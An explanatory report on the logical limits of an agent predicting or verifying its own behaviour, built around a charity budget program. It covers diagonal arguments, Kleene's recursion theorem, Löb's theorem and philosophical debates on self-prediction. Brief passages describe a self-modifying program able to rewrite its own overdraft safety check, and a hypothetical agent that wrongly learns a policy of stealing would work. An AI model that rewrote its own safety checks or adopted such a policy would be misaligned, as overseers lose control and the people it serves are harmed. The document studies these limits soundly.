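# Self-reference limits on an agent predicting and verifying its own future behaviour

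## What does it mean for an agent to predict or verify itself?

Between 1931 and 1955, Kurt Gödel, Alan Turing, Henry Gordon Rice and Martin Löb proved the best-known results in mathematical logic and computability theory about systems that refer to themselves. Each result limits what a general method or a formal proof system can establish about programs and proofs, and these limits also apply to a program that examines its own code. Artificial intelligence researchers took up the results because a program allowed to edit itself ought to find out what the edited version will do before it makes the edit, and the people responsible for the program want to know too.

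Here, an "agent" is a program that chooses actions, together with the machine it runs on. An embedded agent is part of the environment it has to model, so a full account of the environment would include the agent. A program that can alter its own files has to take the computer it runs on into account, whereas a chess program can ignore its computer because nothing on the board depends on it.

### One program, three tasks

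Suppose a program manages a small charity's budget. Every morning it reads the bank balance and the unpaid invoices, chooses which invoices to pay, and sends the payments. It may also rewrite its own code when it finds a better way to do the job.

In self-prediction, an agent works out a particular future output of its own before producing it. For example, at nine o'clock the program might try to work out whether it will pay the printer's invoice at noon. This question is about a single run on a single set of data, and the answer is yes or no.

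The charity's trustees want a guarantee that no payment, on any day and with any pile of invoices, will take the account below zero. An agent verifies itself when it establishes that all its outputs have a property like this. Trial runs cannot provide the guarantee, because there are infinitely many possible piles of invoices. However, it can be proved without predicting which payments the program will make. Suppose that only this program can draw on the account, and that its code sends a payment only after checking that the amount is no larger than the balance. The balance starts at zero or above, and no single payment can take it from there to below zero, so it never goes below zero. The proof is a few lines long and does not depend on how the program ranks its invoices.

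Now the program drafts a new version of itself that forecasts donations better, and it has to accept or reject the draft. A successor is an agent that another agent builds, or the changed version an agent turns itself into. Approving this successor is hard because the old version, which forecasts less well, presumably cannot work out the new version's payments case by case and has to rely on some general guarantee. The new version will also have permission to rewrite itself, so a guarantee about its payments is of little use unless it extends to the versions that the new version will approve. Once the new code is running, the old code can no longer correct a mistake.

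Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others. A correct forecast of today's noon payment does not establish what the agent will do tomorrow. The printer cannot tell from the overdraft guarantee what the agent will pay. The short proof about the old version applies to the new one only if somebody checks that the line comparing the amount with the balance is still there.

### Halting, proof and truth

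Stating the limits exactly requires some terms from computability theory and logic. In this report, run(p, x) means the output of program p on input x, if there is one. For example, the budget program might look for a repayment plan that suits every creditor by trying one plan after another, with no upper limit on the number of months. If a suitable plan exists, the search finds it and halts. If none exists, the search runs forever, and someone who has watched it for a week can't tell whether a suitable plan is still to come. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* calls a function total if it has a value for every input, and partial if it has no value for some inputs. A programmer can make the search total by capping it at 120 months, but it will then miss a plan that needs 121.

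A program is a text, stored as a string of bytes that can be read as one large number, so a program can take another program as its input. An interpreter is a program that takes any program p and any input x and computes run(p, x). One can also mechanically turn a program with two inputs into a program with one by fixing the first input. Different programs can compute the same function. For example, two versions of the budget program may differ on every line and still make the same payments. Every computable function has infinitely many programs, since one can always pad a program with an instruction that adds 1 and another that subtracts it.

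A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference explicit enough for a machine to check whether a given text is a proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, which has axioms for zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, and a scheme of induction: if a property holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number. The overdraft proof above used induction on the number of payments. Peano arithmetic is only about numbers, but it can express claims about programs because texts can be coded as numbers. "The program, given today's data, pays the printer" becomes "there is a number that codes the full record of a run that ends in this payment". If that sentence is true, Peano arithmetic proves it, because the record can be written out and checked line by line. "No run ends in an overdraft" becomes a sentence about all numbers, and checking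 them one by one would never finish.

Proofs are also texts, so they have code numbers too. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, □φ means that the sentence φ is provable in some fixed theory, such as Peano arithmetic, or equivalently that some number codes a proof of φ. □φ is therefore itself a sentence of arithmetic, which the theory may or may not prove. It is also a different claim from φ. If φ is "no run ends in an overdraft", then φ is about the charity's money, while □φ is about the existence of a proof. An agent that acts on proofs has to infer φ from □φ.

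Three properties of theories bear on that step:

- A theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation.
- A theory is *complete* if, for every sentence of its language, it proves either the sentence or its negation.
- A theory is *sound* if it proves only true statements.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, the first theorem is that no consistent theory with a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is complete. The entry cautions that "unprovable" always means unprovable in a particular theory, since any sentence is trivially provable in a theory that takes it as an axiom. It also notes that some useful theories are complete, such as the arithmetic of addition without multiplication, in which a machine can decide every sentence.

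A sound theory is consistent, because a sentence and its negation are never both true. But a consistent theory can be unsound, which would matter to the budget program, so consistency is not enough for a theory that an agent will act on. One example is Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, so adding the axiom creates no contradiction even though the axiom is false. An agent that relied on the enlarged theory could find a formally correct proof that a search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic will halt, then start the search and wait for ever.

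### Whether an agent fits inside its own head

All three tasks would look easier if the agent held a complete model of itself. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue that it cannot. They compare two imaginary agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside it and can hold the whole game in his mind, so he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve and is made of the same parts as everything else in it. Theories of rational choice mostly describe agents like Alexei. The purest case is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. AIXI weighs every computable environment but is itself uncomputable, so it is more computationally powerful than anything it reasons about.

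In an informal survey, Demski and Garrabrant argue that Emmy, an embedded agent, cannot hold an exact model of her environment, "at least not in any straightforward way", because she is smaller than it. Such a model would include an exact model of Emmy herself, which would have to be as big as she is.

Counting bits makes the claim about the self-model exact. Say a machine has n bits of memory and reserves m of them, fewer than n, for a description of the whole memory. A literal copy would need all n bits, leaving none for the code that reads it. A compressed description can be correct in at most 2ᵐ of the memory's 2ⁿ states, because the reserved bits can take only 2ᵐ values and each value describes at most one state. If 20 bits remain outside the reserved part, at most one state in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, contains a correct description of itself. Even in those states, the description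 fixes the other 20 bits, so the machine cannot use them to record a new invoice without making the description false.

So a memory of n bits cannot hold a faithful copy of its own full current state and anything more. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) trace most of the impossibility results they survey to a similar mismatch in size, and add a broader result of their own, that no agent can be perfectly self-aware. They define awareness of something as observing it and modelling it predictively. They class their argument as a proof sketch, and it should carry less weight than the bit-counting argument, which needs no definition of awareness.

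### Programs that contain their own text

A well-known programming exercise seems to contradict all this. The following line is a complete program in the language Python, and when it runs it prints exactly itself:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

Programmers call such a program a quine. In this 41-character line, the text between the quotation marks is a 21-character template with a slot, written %r. The instruction at the end of the line fills the slot with the template itself, in quotation marks, turns the doubled percent sign into a single one, and prints the result. Because the program uses the same text as both the template and the filling, the template doesn't have to contain itself, only a slot where a copy will go.

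John von Neumann arrived at the same arrangement in the late 1940s, in a design for a machine that builds copies of itself from loose parts. The machine carries a blueprint. One component follows the blueprint to build a new machine, and another copies the blueprint without interpreting it.

A program can do more with its own text than print it. Stephen Kleene proved the general result, his recursion theorem, in 1938. In a common form of the theorem, every total computable function f that turns programs into programs has a program e that behaves exactly like f(e). This means that for every input x, either run(e, x) and run(f(e), x) are equal or neither has a value.

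The proof is short. For any program u, let d(u) be the program that, given x, first runs u on u's own text, then treats the result as a program and runs it on x. One can write down d(u) even when u never halts on its own text, so d is total. Let v be a program that computes f(d(u)) from u, and set e = d(v). Then:

run(e, x) = run(d(v), x) = run(run(v, v), x) = run(f(d(v)), x) = run(f(e), x)

The first and last steps follow from the choice of e, the second from the definition of d, and the third from the definition of v.

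A second form of the theorem is more useful for thinking about agents. For any program Q with two inputs, there is a program p such that run(p, x) = Q(p, x). This follows from the first form if f(p) is the program obtained by fixing Q's first input at p. A programmer may therefore write "let p be the text of this program" as an ordinary line of code, and the rest of the program may then count the characters of p, edit p, or pass p to an interpreter. A real budget program would read its own file from the disk, but the theorem shows that it doesn't need to. Demski and Garrabrant use this technique to define a toy agent and a toy universe as two programs that refer to each other.

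Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use the theorem to build a program that improves itself. Their construction has three working parts:

- A simulator takes the text of a program and runs it for at most T steps, keeping a record of the run.
- An evaluator reads the record and returns a verdict, such as a score.
- A modifier takes the verdict and the old text and writes a new text.

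If each of the three parts always halts, the whole chain does too, and Kleene's theorem guarantees a program that obtains its own text, passes it through the chain and outputs the result as its successor. The successor then does the same. In the charity's case, the simulated run might show the program paying an invoice late. The evaluator would lower its score, and the modifier would rank due dates higher.

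The text of such a program has two regions, much like the quine. The body holds the simulator, the code that controls the loop, the settings (which evaluator, which modifier, what value of T) and the code for everything else the program does. The other region is an encoded description of the body, from which the program rebuilds its full source. After each edit to the body, the program writes a new description to match. Replacing the simulator or the control code takes more care because that code carries out the edits. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the program first stores the new code as inert data, then redirects its starting point to the new code, and only then overwrites the old code.

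Zhang and colleagues prove that a program of this design can reach any source code in a finite number of steps, and conclude that nothing inside the program is guaranteed to protect a safety rule written into its source. In the charity's program, the line that compares each payment with the balance could be rewritten like any other. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and modifiers chosen to produce the desired code, so the theorem describes only what the architecture allows under some choice of parts. A particular budget program, with a given evaluator, modifier and stream of invoices, follows a single path, and the theorem does not establish whether that path ever changes the overdraft check. A companion theorem on foresight, which follows from Rice's theorem about the behaviour of programs, shows that no procedure that always halts can correctly decide, for every successor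 the program might reach, whether that successor performs up to a given standard. The construction belongs to computability theory. Zhang and colleagues say it does not show that any existing language model works like this, and they review the evidence on language models separately.

### From code to behaviour

The bit count and Kleene's theorem do not conflict, because the count covers the full state of a running machine, including the ledger, the unfinished sums and any self-description, while the theorem covers only the code. A program does not have to store a second full-length copy of its code. It can keep a description in one part of its text and expand it when needed. Zhang and colleagues note that no finite string contains an exact copy of itself as a proper part, so a self-contained program's description of itself must be one from which another part of the program generates the rest.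 The expanded text takes up memory, which is part of the machine but not part of the program's text. The quine, for example, needs memory for the 41 characters it rebuilds. An agent with enough spare memory can therefore hold a complete description of its program, but it can never hold a complete copy of its whole current state with room left over.

For some purposes, an agent can learn a great deal from its complete program text. The overdraft proof needed nothing else. But even a short program's behaviour can be hard to work out from its text. Consider a program of a few lines that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and halts at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Whether it halts depends on a question that Christian Goldbach raised in 1742 and that mathematicians have been unable to answer for more than two and a half centuries. An agent with those lines in its code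 would face the same difficulty, even if it had a perfect copy of the code.

A program that predicts its own behaviour by simulating itself may reach its step limit while its copy is still doing the same. Suppose the budget program begins every morning by simulating itself on that morning's data for T = 1,000,000 steps, and the interpreter takes ten real steps for each simulated one. The program then spends ten million steps simulating the first million steps of its copy. The copy also begins by simulating itself, which would take it ten million steps, so at the cut-off it is about a tenth of the way through and has not yet reached the invoices. Raising T doesn't help, because it lengthens the copy's simulation in the same proportion. Zhang and colleagues impose the limit because their simulator has to be total, meaning that it always halts. Without a limit, the program would run a copy that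 runs a copy, and so on forever, and no payment would be made at any level.

A designer can avoid this by having the program simulate only the routine that ranks the invoices, and not the self-simulation. The routine halts, and its result correctly forecasts the noon payments as long as the rest of the program follows it. But one line of code could make the program do the opposite of what is forecast, and a diagonal argument uses that line to derive a limit on self-prediction that no amount of memory removes.

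## Can an agent work out what it will do before it does it?

Many agents can work out what they will do before they do it, but no single method works for all agents. The proof shows how to construct, for any proposed method, an agent whose behaviour that method fails to predict.

Suppose a programmer offers a program P that predicts agents. P reads the text of an agent a and the agent's data x, always halts, and outputs either "pay" or "wait" as its forecast of what a will output on x. Suppose also that P is right about every agent that outputs one of these two words. A second programmer now writes an agent c that does the following:

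1. It obtains its own text, which Kleene's recursion theorem allows any program to do.
2. It runs P on that text and on this morning's data x.
3. If P outputs "pay", c outputs "wait". If P outputs "wait", c outputs "pay".

Because P always halts, c always outputs one of the two words, but never the one P predicted. This contradicts the assumption that P is right about every such agent, so no program both always answers and always predicts correctly. The proof is a diagonal argument, which constructs an object that applies a supposedly universal method to itself and does the opposite of the result. The name comes from Georg Cantor's 1891 proof, which constructed a row missing from an infinite table by changing every entry on the diagonal.

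Other programs can predict the agent c. One of them runs P on c and reverses the answer. But that program, like every other program that always answers, has a contrary agent of its own that it predicts incorrectly.

The assumption that P always halts matters. An interpreter that runs a on x correctly predicts a's output whenever there is one. But if c uses the interpreter as its predictor, this starts the same endless chain of copies as a self-simulation without a step limit. The interpreter never returns a forecast, so it is never wrong about c, and c neither pays nor waits.

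Alan Turing's 1936 proof about computing machines has the same structure. The version now given in textbooks assumes a program H that always halts and correctly determines whether any program p halts on any input x. One can then write a program that runs H on its own code, loops forever if H outputs "halts", and halts if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong about this program, so H cannot exist.

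H could be used to predict any agent by checking whether the agent halts and, if it does, running it to get its answer. The argument about P is therefore a second proof that H is impossible. It also rules out a predictor with a weaker requirement than H, which must be right about programs that never halt. P is still wrong about c even if it may output anything for agents that never answer.

### Predictors with a time limit

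An agent that has to act by noon needs a forecast before noon. Suppose a predictor P answers within 1,000,000 steps for all agents and data of the size in question. A contrary agent contains P's code, runs it on itself, and does the opposite of what P predicts. If rebuilding its own text and reversing the answer take another 300 steps (0.3 microseconds at a billion steps a second), the agent acts by step 1,000,300, and P is wrong about it. Giving P a billion steps does not help, because a new contrary agent containing that version of P acts by step 1,000,000,300.

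P can predict agents that act well before its own step limit. If P needs ten steps to simulate each of an agent's steps and has a million steps available, it can run any agent that acts within 100,000 steps and output the result.

A cleverer predictor cannot always avoid running the agent. Suppose a method S could forecast what any program will have output by step T, in only √T steps. For T = 1,000,000,000,000, S would take a million steps. An agent that runs S on itself for this T and then does the opposite of the forecast would act by about step 1,000,300. The forecast would be wrong, because this is well within the trillion steps it covers.

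Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the general result behind this example, the time hierarchy theorem, in 1965. They showed that, given enough extra time, programs can solve problems that no program can solve in less time. For example, there are yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in about n³ steps, where n is the length of the question, but that no program can solve in about n² steps. For a question of 1,000 symbols, n³ is a billion and n² is a million.

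The proof uses another contrary program, D. Each question contains the text of some program q, followed by any amount of padding. D runs q on the question for up to n³ steps and, if q finishes, outputs the opposite of q's answer. Suppose some q solves the same problem as D in about n² steps. With enough padding, n³ is so much larger than n² that D finishes running q even though the interpreter slows q down. D then outputs the opposite of q's answer to that question, so q does not solve the same problem.

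Because the interpreter is slow, the theorem can't rule out small general speedups. On the usual model, a Turing machine with several tapes, it applies only when the larger time limit exceeds the smaller by more than a logarithmic factor. That is still enough to rule out a general method that cuts a trillion steps to a million.

### What an agent can still find out

The theorem applies to methods that must work for every program, but particular programs often have shortcuts. A loop that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 performs a million additions, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same total, 500,000,500,000, in three operations. A predictor that recognises the loop can answer long before the loop finishes. If the charity's budget program pays invoices strictly in order of their due dates, anyone with the invoices and the bank balance can forecast the noon payments by hand.

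The theorem is also about step counts on one kind of machine. An outside predictor with a faster computer can run a copy of the agent and get the result before the agent acts, but an agent that predicts itself on its own computer doesn't have this advantage.

It can, however, learn its output by computing it. If the invoices do not change during the morning, the budget program can run its ranking routine at nine o'clock and determine what it will pay at noon. But once the routine has finished, the program has already decided. In general, an agent cannot expect to learn what it will decide in much less time than it takes to decide.

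A predictor can also avoid error by sometimes answering "don't know". For example, P could run an agent for T steps, output the result if there is one, and otherwise output "don't know". This program always halts and is never wrong. If the contrary agent c pays when the answer is "don't know", P runs c for T steps, finds that c is still running P, and outputs "don't know", so c pays. An outside observer can predict the payment, but P cannot output that prediction without making it false.

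### When the subject learns the forecast

The contrary agent must get the forecast in time to act on it. Philosophers discussed the same situation in people and machines before computer scientists proved the time hierarchy theorem. In *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics* (1950), Karl Popper argued that a calculating machine cannot predict all of its own future states, even if it obeys classical physics and has complete knowledge of the laws. One reason he gave was that recording information about itself changes the machine, so the information goes out of date. He also drew on Gödel's work, as Takács notes in a recent discussion of the argument.

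Popper distinguished being determined from being predictable. Rummens and Cuypers similarly distinguish a universe whose future an outside observer could calculate from one whose future some part of it could calculate. The contrary agent shows why this distinction is useful, because it is a deterministic program that an observer can predict by running a copy, as long as the observer keeps the forecast from it. Takács concludes that scientific determinism contradicts itself, but the argument supports this only if the definition of determinism includes prediction from inside the universe.

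Donald MacKay's *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960) considered a scientist who can work out a person's choice from the state of the person's brain. The calculation describes the brain before the person receives the forecast, so the forecast can be correct if the scientist keeps it secret. If the person comes to believe it, the brain changes, and the forecast may become false. The scientist could allow for this and look for a forecast that will come true if the person believes it. But its truth would then depend on the person believing it, so someone who rejected it would not be making a mistake. MacKay concluded that before the choice there is no forecast that the person would be bound to accept.

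In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), Michael Scriven tried to show that a person could defeat a prediction even if the predictor kept it secret. He imagined someone whose main aim is to avoid doing what the predictor forecasts. This person has the same data and laws as the predictor, repeats the calculation to learn the forecast, and then does something else. Scriven meant the argument to hold no matter how much the predictor knew or could calculate.

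David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in *Scriven on human unpredictability* (1966) that Scriven had assumed both people could finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the avoider will calculate, and the avoider has to repeat the predictor's calculation. If the avoider needs 300 more steps than the predictor, and the predictor needs at least as many steps as the avoider, they cannot both finish. The forecast succeeds if the predictor can calculate for longer than the avoider, and fails if the avoider can calculate for longer.

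The reply works for two people with separate computers, but not for an agent that predicts itself. That agent has its own forecast as soon as the calculation ends and needs only a few more steps to act against it. Amanda Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes that full information about a free agent and its situation will not always make its action predictable, even if no part of its choice is random. A contrary agent that can see the forecast is an example, if one counts it as free.

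### Forecasts that stay correct when known

An agent that learns a forecast need not act against it. When the forecast is a plain "pay" or "wait", the agent can respond in four ways:

| Agent's response | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Pays whatever the forecast | "pay" |
| Waits whatever the forecast | "wait" |
| Does what the forecast says | "pay" and "wait" |
| Does the opposite | none |

Only the last kind of agent makes a correct announced forecast impossible. Demski and Garrabrant point out a different problem with the agent that follows the forecast, which is that a predictor can control it by choosing which correct forecast to announce.

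The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani examined the same problem in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). They showed that, under fairly general conditions, a correct public economic forecast exists if a correct private one does, even though businesses react to the public one. Many people had thought that this reaction would tend to make a published forecast false.

Suppose farmers plant more wheat when they expect a high price, so that a published forecast of f dollars leads to an actual price of 12 − f/2 dollars. A forecast of 10 dollars leads to a price of 7, and a forecast of 6 leads to a price of 9. But a forecast of 8 leads to a price of 8, so it is right even though the farmers respond to it. The number 8 is a fixed point of the reaction, meaning a value that the reaction leaves unchanged.

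Grunberg and Modigliani needed to assume that the price reacts to the forecast without leaving a fixed range, and that a small change in the forecast never makes the price jump. With one price, the actual price is at least as high as the forecast when the forecast is at the lower bound, and at most as high when it is at the upper bound. As the forecast rises from one bound to the other, it must equal the actual price somewhere. Grunberg and Modigliani used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to extend this result to any number of prices.

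The same idea applies to the contrary agent if the forecast is a probability. Suppose the budget program has a source of random numbers and responds to the forecast "you will pay with probability p" by paying with probability 1 − p. If the forecast is 0.9, for example, it pays with probability 0.1. The forecast is correct only if p = 1 − p, which gives p = 1/2. Since the rule is in its own code, the program can solve this equation itself and correctly announce that it will pay with probability 1/2.

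Over 1,000 mornings, the agent will pay on about 500. The printer learns very little from the forecast because it doesn't identify which mornings these will be. Still, the probability is correct, and the agent knows it while acting. The only alternative, a definite yes or no, would always be wrong.

The proof requires the agent's behaviour to change continuously with p, the forecast probability that it will pay. Suppose the agent is certain to pay if p is below 1/2 and certain to wait otherwise. Its behaviour then jumps at 1/2, and no value of p is correct. Reflective oracles, an idealised construction for agents that reason about each other, avoid this failure by randomising exactly at such thresholds.

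### Probabilities for acts that one is still choosing

Some philosophers would object to the forecast of 1/2 for another reason. They hold that an agent should not assign any probability to an act while still deciding whether to perform it. This thesis is usually called "deliberation crowds out prediction", a phrase that comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi.

Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a model of decision making should not include the agent's probabilities for the acts it is choosing between. His main reason was that "probabilities for acts play no role in decision making". An agent choosing an act considers what each act is likely to lead to and how good those results would be, then takes the best. This comparison doesn't use the probability that the agent will take any particular act.

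*Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) sets out and disputes another of Spohn's arguments, which is about bets. Philosophers often measure how probable someone thinks an event is by the odds at which that person will bet on it. Suppose you are choosing a wine and would pay a dollar to have white instead of red. Somebody offers you a bet on your ordering red that costs $1 and returns $3. You take the bet and order red, because the $2 gain is more than the dollar's worth of enjoyment you give up. You would also take a bet that costs $98 and returns $100, since it gains you $2 as well. If the event were outside your control, the first bet would be worth taking only if you thought the event more than a third likely, and the second only if you thought it more than 98% likely. Your willingness to take both bets therefore doesn't show how likely you thought you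 were to order red.

In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) uses bets to reach a stronger conclusion. Suppose this time that you prefer red, and that a bet pays $10 if you order it. You should buy the bet at any price below $10, since you can then order red and collect, so your fair price is $10. If fair prices measure probabilities, you are certain that you will order red. But Levi also holds that someone who is deliberating has to regard every option as a serious possibility. If you are certain that you will order red, white is no longer an option, and the principles of rational choice have nothing left to rule out. Levi blames this result on assigning probabilities to the options at all.

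Rabinowicz replies that being willing to take a bet together with an act does not show that one would take the bet on its own. Levi answers that a deliberating agent controls both the bet and the act, so it never chooses the bet on its own. He concedes that an agent can have probabilities for its own options without contradicting itself, but calls them "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned".

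Alan Hájek rejects the thesis outright in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). He thinks the arguments from betting fail because a bet can change the event it is about. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would expect to lie awake. A bet on one's own choice can change that choice in the same way, so its price is a poor measure of what one believed before the offer.

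Hájek also questions the inference that an agent who is certain what it will do has no other options. Someone who is certain they will order red wine is still able to order white. Someone may also be certain that they will choose rationally without yet knowing which choice is rational, and they deliberate to find out. A perfectly rational being who saw the answer at once would not need to deliberate.

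The prohibition would also apply to other beliefs. In one of Hájek's examples, a man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq and believes that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. He must therefore give the same probability to her being worried as to his going to Iraq. If he may not assign a probability to going, he may not assign one to her being worried either, even though he is not deliberating about her feelings.

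Hájek cites Brian Skyrms's 1990 model of deliberation against Spohn's claim that probabilities for acts have no use. In the model, an agent starts with a probability for each option and uses these to calculate how good each option would be. It raises the probability of options that are better than the average, weighted by the current probabilities, and then recalculates. The probability of the chosen act approaches 1 by the moment of decision. In a later version by Frank Arntzenius, the process can instead settle at intermediate probabilities, much as the contrary agent's forecast settles at 1/2.

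Liu and Price defend the thesis against Hájek by treating it as a case of what philosophers call transparency. When someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you normally think about the weather and not about your own mind. On their view, a similar feature of first-person thought explains why an agent cannot treat a choice it is making as something to forecast.

A program clearly can assign a probability to its own choice before making it. While its ranking routine is still running, the budget program can store 0.7 as the probability that it will pay the printer, and use that number to decide how much cash to move out of savings. Levi's concession covers this case, because the program does not use the number to rank the invoices. The remaining dispute is whether such a number can help with the ranking itself, and Skyrms's model is good evidence that it can. The contrary-agent argument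 does not support Levi's thesis either, because it rules out a method that always forecasts correctly, and an agent can be 70% confident without having such a method.

Certainty before the choice causes a more definite problem. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that judges each option by the probability of a good result given that option. It calculates this by dividing the probability that it takes the option and gets a good result by the probability that it takes the option. If the agent is certain that it will pay, the probability of waiting is 0. To evaluate waiting, it would have to divide 0 by 0, so it has no estimate of what would happen if it waited. This supports Levi's weaker requirement, that a deliberating agent should not rule out its options in advance, but not a ban on intermediate probabilities.

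Demski and Garrabrant discuss one remedy, in which the agent takes a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. This is a mild version of the contrary agent. Over many similar choices, the agent learns what each option leads to, but what it learns can be wrong. They imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read its code. The interviewer may overlook one random theft but not a policy of stealing, so the agent would wrongly learn from the random theft that a policy of stealing would work.

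### Physical devices and chaotic systems

In *Physical limits of inference*, David Wolpert (2007) states the limit without mentioning programs or steps. He starts with the set U of all possible histories of the universe. A device consists of two functions on U. For a history u, X(u) is the device's setup and Y(u) is its conclusion, either 1 (yes) or −1 (no). The device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity can take, some setup guarantees that the device correctly answers whether the quantity has that value.

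If the quantity is the device's own conclusion, one of the questions is "will the conclusion be no?" The device's answer is its conclusion, and a correct answer is yes exactly when the conclusion is no, so the setup would have to guarantee Y(u) = −Y(u). Neither 1 nor −1 satisfies this equation, so no device can infer its own conclusion.

The proof does not use the laws of physics, the speed of the device or the order of events. It would hold even for a machine more powerful than any computer. Wolpert's later paper *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) adds that it holds even if the universe has finitely many possible states. Wolpert takes the result to show that Pierre-Simon Laplace was wrong, "in a limited sense", to think that someone who knew enough about the present could predict the future without error.

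Wolpert also proves that two devices cannot infer each other if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. If they could, some setup of the first would guarantee that Y₁ = Y₂, and some setup of the second would guarantee that Y₂ = −Y₁. In a history with both setups, Y₁ would equal −Y₁. The result resembles Lewis and Richardson's reply to Scriven in that at most one of two independent predictors can always be right about the other, but Wolpert assumes nothing about calculating time.

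Wolpert's first result concerns a device that must answer a question about its own answer in that same answer, so it limits an agent's forecasts of its own actions less than it seems to. The budget program can write its forecasts to one file and its payments to another, and the result does not prevent it from forecasting the payments unless they depend on the forecasts. Wolpert also rejects an earlier claim that learning a forecast must invalidate it, and points out that engineers deal with such feedback in adaptive control theory.

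Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, tries to combine the logical limits with chaos. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If ε is the initial error, δ is the largest error one will tolerate, and λ is the rate of growth, forecasts fail after a time of about

T = (1/λ) ln(δ/Cε),

where C is a constant of the system. For example, take C = 1 and suppose that the error doubles every day. An initial error of one millimetre grows to a kilometre in about 20 days. Measuring a thousand times more precisely gains only about 10 more. Ganguly argues that an agent cannot, in general, compute how far ahead its own predictions will stay accurate.

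The paper adds little to the classical argument. Ganguly claims new results only about the combination of incompleteness and chaos, and offers a proof sketch for them. Ganguly writes that the problem "relates to the halting problem" but does not show how to turn a question about halting into one about a prediction horizon. One can supply this step by building, for any program p, an environment that matches the agent's predictions while p is running and departs from them once p halts. The agent's predictions then fail at some point if and only if p halts, so a general method for computing the horizon would solve the halting problem. This proof needs only Turing's theorem and does not use chaos.

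Chaos limits forecasts of things that an agent measures imprecisely, such as the weather. A digital agent forecasting its own computation can start from an exact copy of its code and data, so there is no initial error to grow. Ganguly's sketch also uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem to argue that a reasoning system may be unable to verify its own predictions. But a system that cannot prove its own consistency may still prove that a particular predictor's error stays within a given bound.

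## Why can an agent not prove that its own reasoning is sound?

An agent that acts on proofs depends on its theory being sound. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and Löb's theorem show that the agent cannot prove this within the theory, unless the theory is inconsistent, in which case it proves everything. Both theorems apply to any theory that includes Peano arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list.

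Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) states that a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency if it contains enough arithmetic and an algorithm can list its axioms. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including 0 = 1, so we can express consistency as "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1", or "not □(0 = 1)", where □ means "is provable in the theory".

Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows that a theory can prove its own soundness only for sentences it already proves. The soundness schema of a theory is the set of statements "if this theory proves φ, then φ", written □φ → φ, with one for each sentence φ. If the theory proves φ, then it also proves □φ → φ, because a conditional with a true second half is true. Löb showed that the converse also holds, so if the theory proves □φ → φ, it proves φ.

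Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety* that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is false. Suppose φ is 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to the claim that 0 = 1 is not provable, which means that the theory is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proved this claim would also prove 0 = 1.

The theorem is just as restrictive for sentences that may well be true, such as Goldbach's conjecture about sums of two primes. If Peano arithmetic does not prove the conjecture, it also does not prove the statement "if Peano arithmetic proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true."

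### The proof of Löb's theorem

The proof resembles Curry's paradox, which uses the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." If we assume the sentence is true, then what it says holds, and its first half holds too, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists. That is exactly what the sentence says, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists.

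Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable", which a theory of arithmetic can express. It uses a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then φ". The diagonal lemma, a general method for constructing sentences that refer to their own code numbers, produces L. The same kind of construction lets a program obtain its own text.

The proof also needs three facts about provability:

- *Fact A.* If the theory proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable. A machine can check the proof, and Peano arithmetic can reproduce any finite check.
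- *Fact B.* The theory proves that if φ → ψ and φ are both provable, then ψ is provable. One joins the two proofs and adds a line.
- *Fact C.* The theory proves that if φ is provable, then "φ is provable" is itself provable. This is Fact A, proved inside the theory.

Now assume that the theory proves □φ → φ. It then proves each of the following lines.

1. □φ → φ. This is the assumption.
2. L is equivalent to □L → φ. L was chosen to say this.
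3. □L → □(□L → φ). If L has a proof, then so does the statement that L makes, by line 2 and Facts A and B.
4. □L → (□□L → □φ). Fact B splits the provable conditional in line 3 into its two halves.
5. □L → □□L. This is Fact C.
6. □L → □φ. If L is provable, line 5 supplies the □□L that line 4 asks for.
7. □L → φ. Line 6 leads from □L to □φ, and line 1 leads from □φ to φ.
8. L. Line 7 is what L says, so L follows by line 2.
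9. □L. The theory has just proved L, so by Fact A it proves that L is provable.
10. φ. This follows from lines 7 and 9.

The proof uses the assumption only at line 7, to get from "φ is provable" to φ. Without the assumption, the proof stops at line 6. The proof doesn't depend on the content of φ, so it works for a claim about what an agent will do as well as for a claim about prime numbers.

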